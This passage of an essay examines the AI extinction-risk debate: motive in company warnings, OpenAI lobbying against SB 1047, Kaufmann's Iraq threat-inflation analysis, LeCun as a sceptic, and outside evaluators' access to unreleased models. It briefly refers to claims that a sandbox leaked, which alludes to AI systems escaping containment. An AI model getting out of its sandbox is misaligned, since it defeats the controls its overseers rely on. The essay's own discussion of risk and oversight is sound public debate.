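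Motive is still worth asking about when a claim rests on someone's word. If Anthropic says an unreleased model is dangerous, outsiders can't check, so it matters whether the company gains from saying so. Amodei's motive doesn't matter when he gives an argument about weights that anyone can follow.

An accusation about motive can also be tested. If companies talked about extinction to get rules that keep out competitors, they should support such rules when a legislature proposes them. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement, and a year later OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047. According to TechSpot, Hinton complained in 2025 that big companies were lobbying for less regulation. This lobbying counts against Ng's theory, at least for OpenAI, although a company might oppose one bill and still hope for another that suits it better.

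### Can a famous sceptic correct an exaggerated threat?

Open debate may not correct the extinction warnings even if they are exaggerated. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why American democracy failed to correct the Bush administration's exaggerated claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. He argued that this was partly because the government controlled the intelligence and had special authority on national security, while the press and independent experts failed to act as a check. On this account, open debate does not correct an exaggerated threat when credible counter-experts are missing or ignored.

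The administration said, for example, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and they were right. Their dissent got little attention before the war, and most of the public never heard of these specialists.

LeCun seems to be the kind of prominent sceptic who was missing in 2002. He is as distinguished as the people he disputes, and newspapers around the world report what he says. He isn't the only prominent sceptic of AI risk. Huang runs one of the world's most valuable companies, and the Trump administration opposes most regulation of AI.

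But the centrifuge specialists were useful because they had a specific reason, based on the tubes themselves, that other engineers could check, not because they were prominent. LeCun also makes claims that others can check when he says that a sandbox leaked or that a design for safe AI would work. Checking them can correct an exaggeration or expose his own mistake. When he says he has "zero concerns" or that Amodei is deluded, he offers only his reputation against Hinton's. The headline of Forlini's article used both of those phrases and did not mention the sandboxes.

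LeCun also lacks the access to evidence that the Energy Department's specialists had. AI companies control the information about their unreleased models much as the government controlled the intelligence on Iraq, so an outside laureate can't tell whether a company is exaggerating or playing down what such a model did. Wood reported that Amodei, in an essay of 12 September 2026, committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. If the evaluators are free to publish their findings, they could check the company's warnings and reassurances more directly than LeCun or Hinton can.
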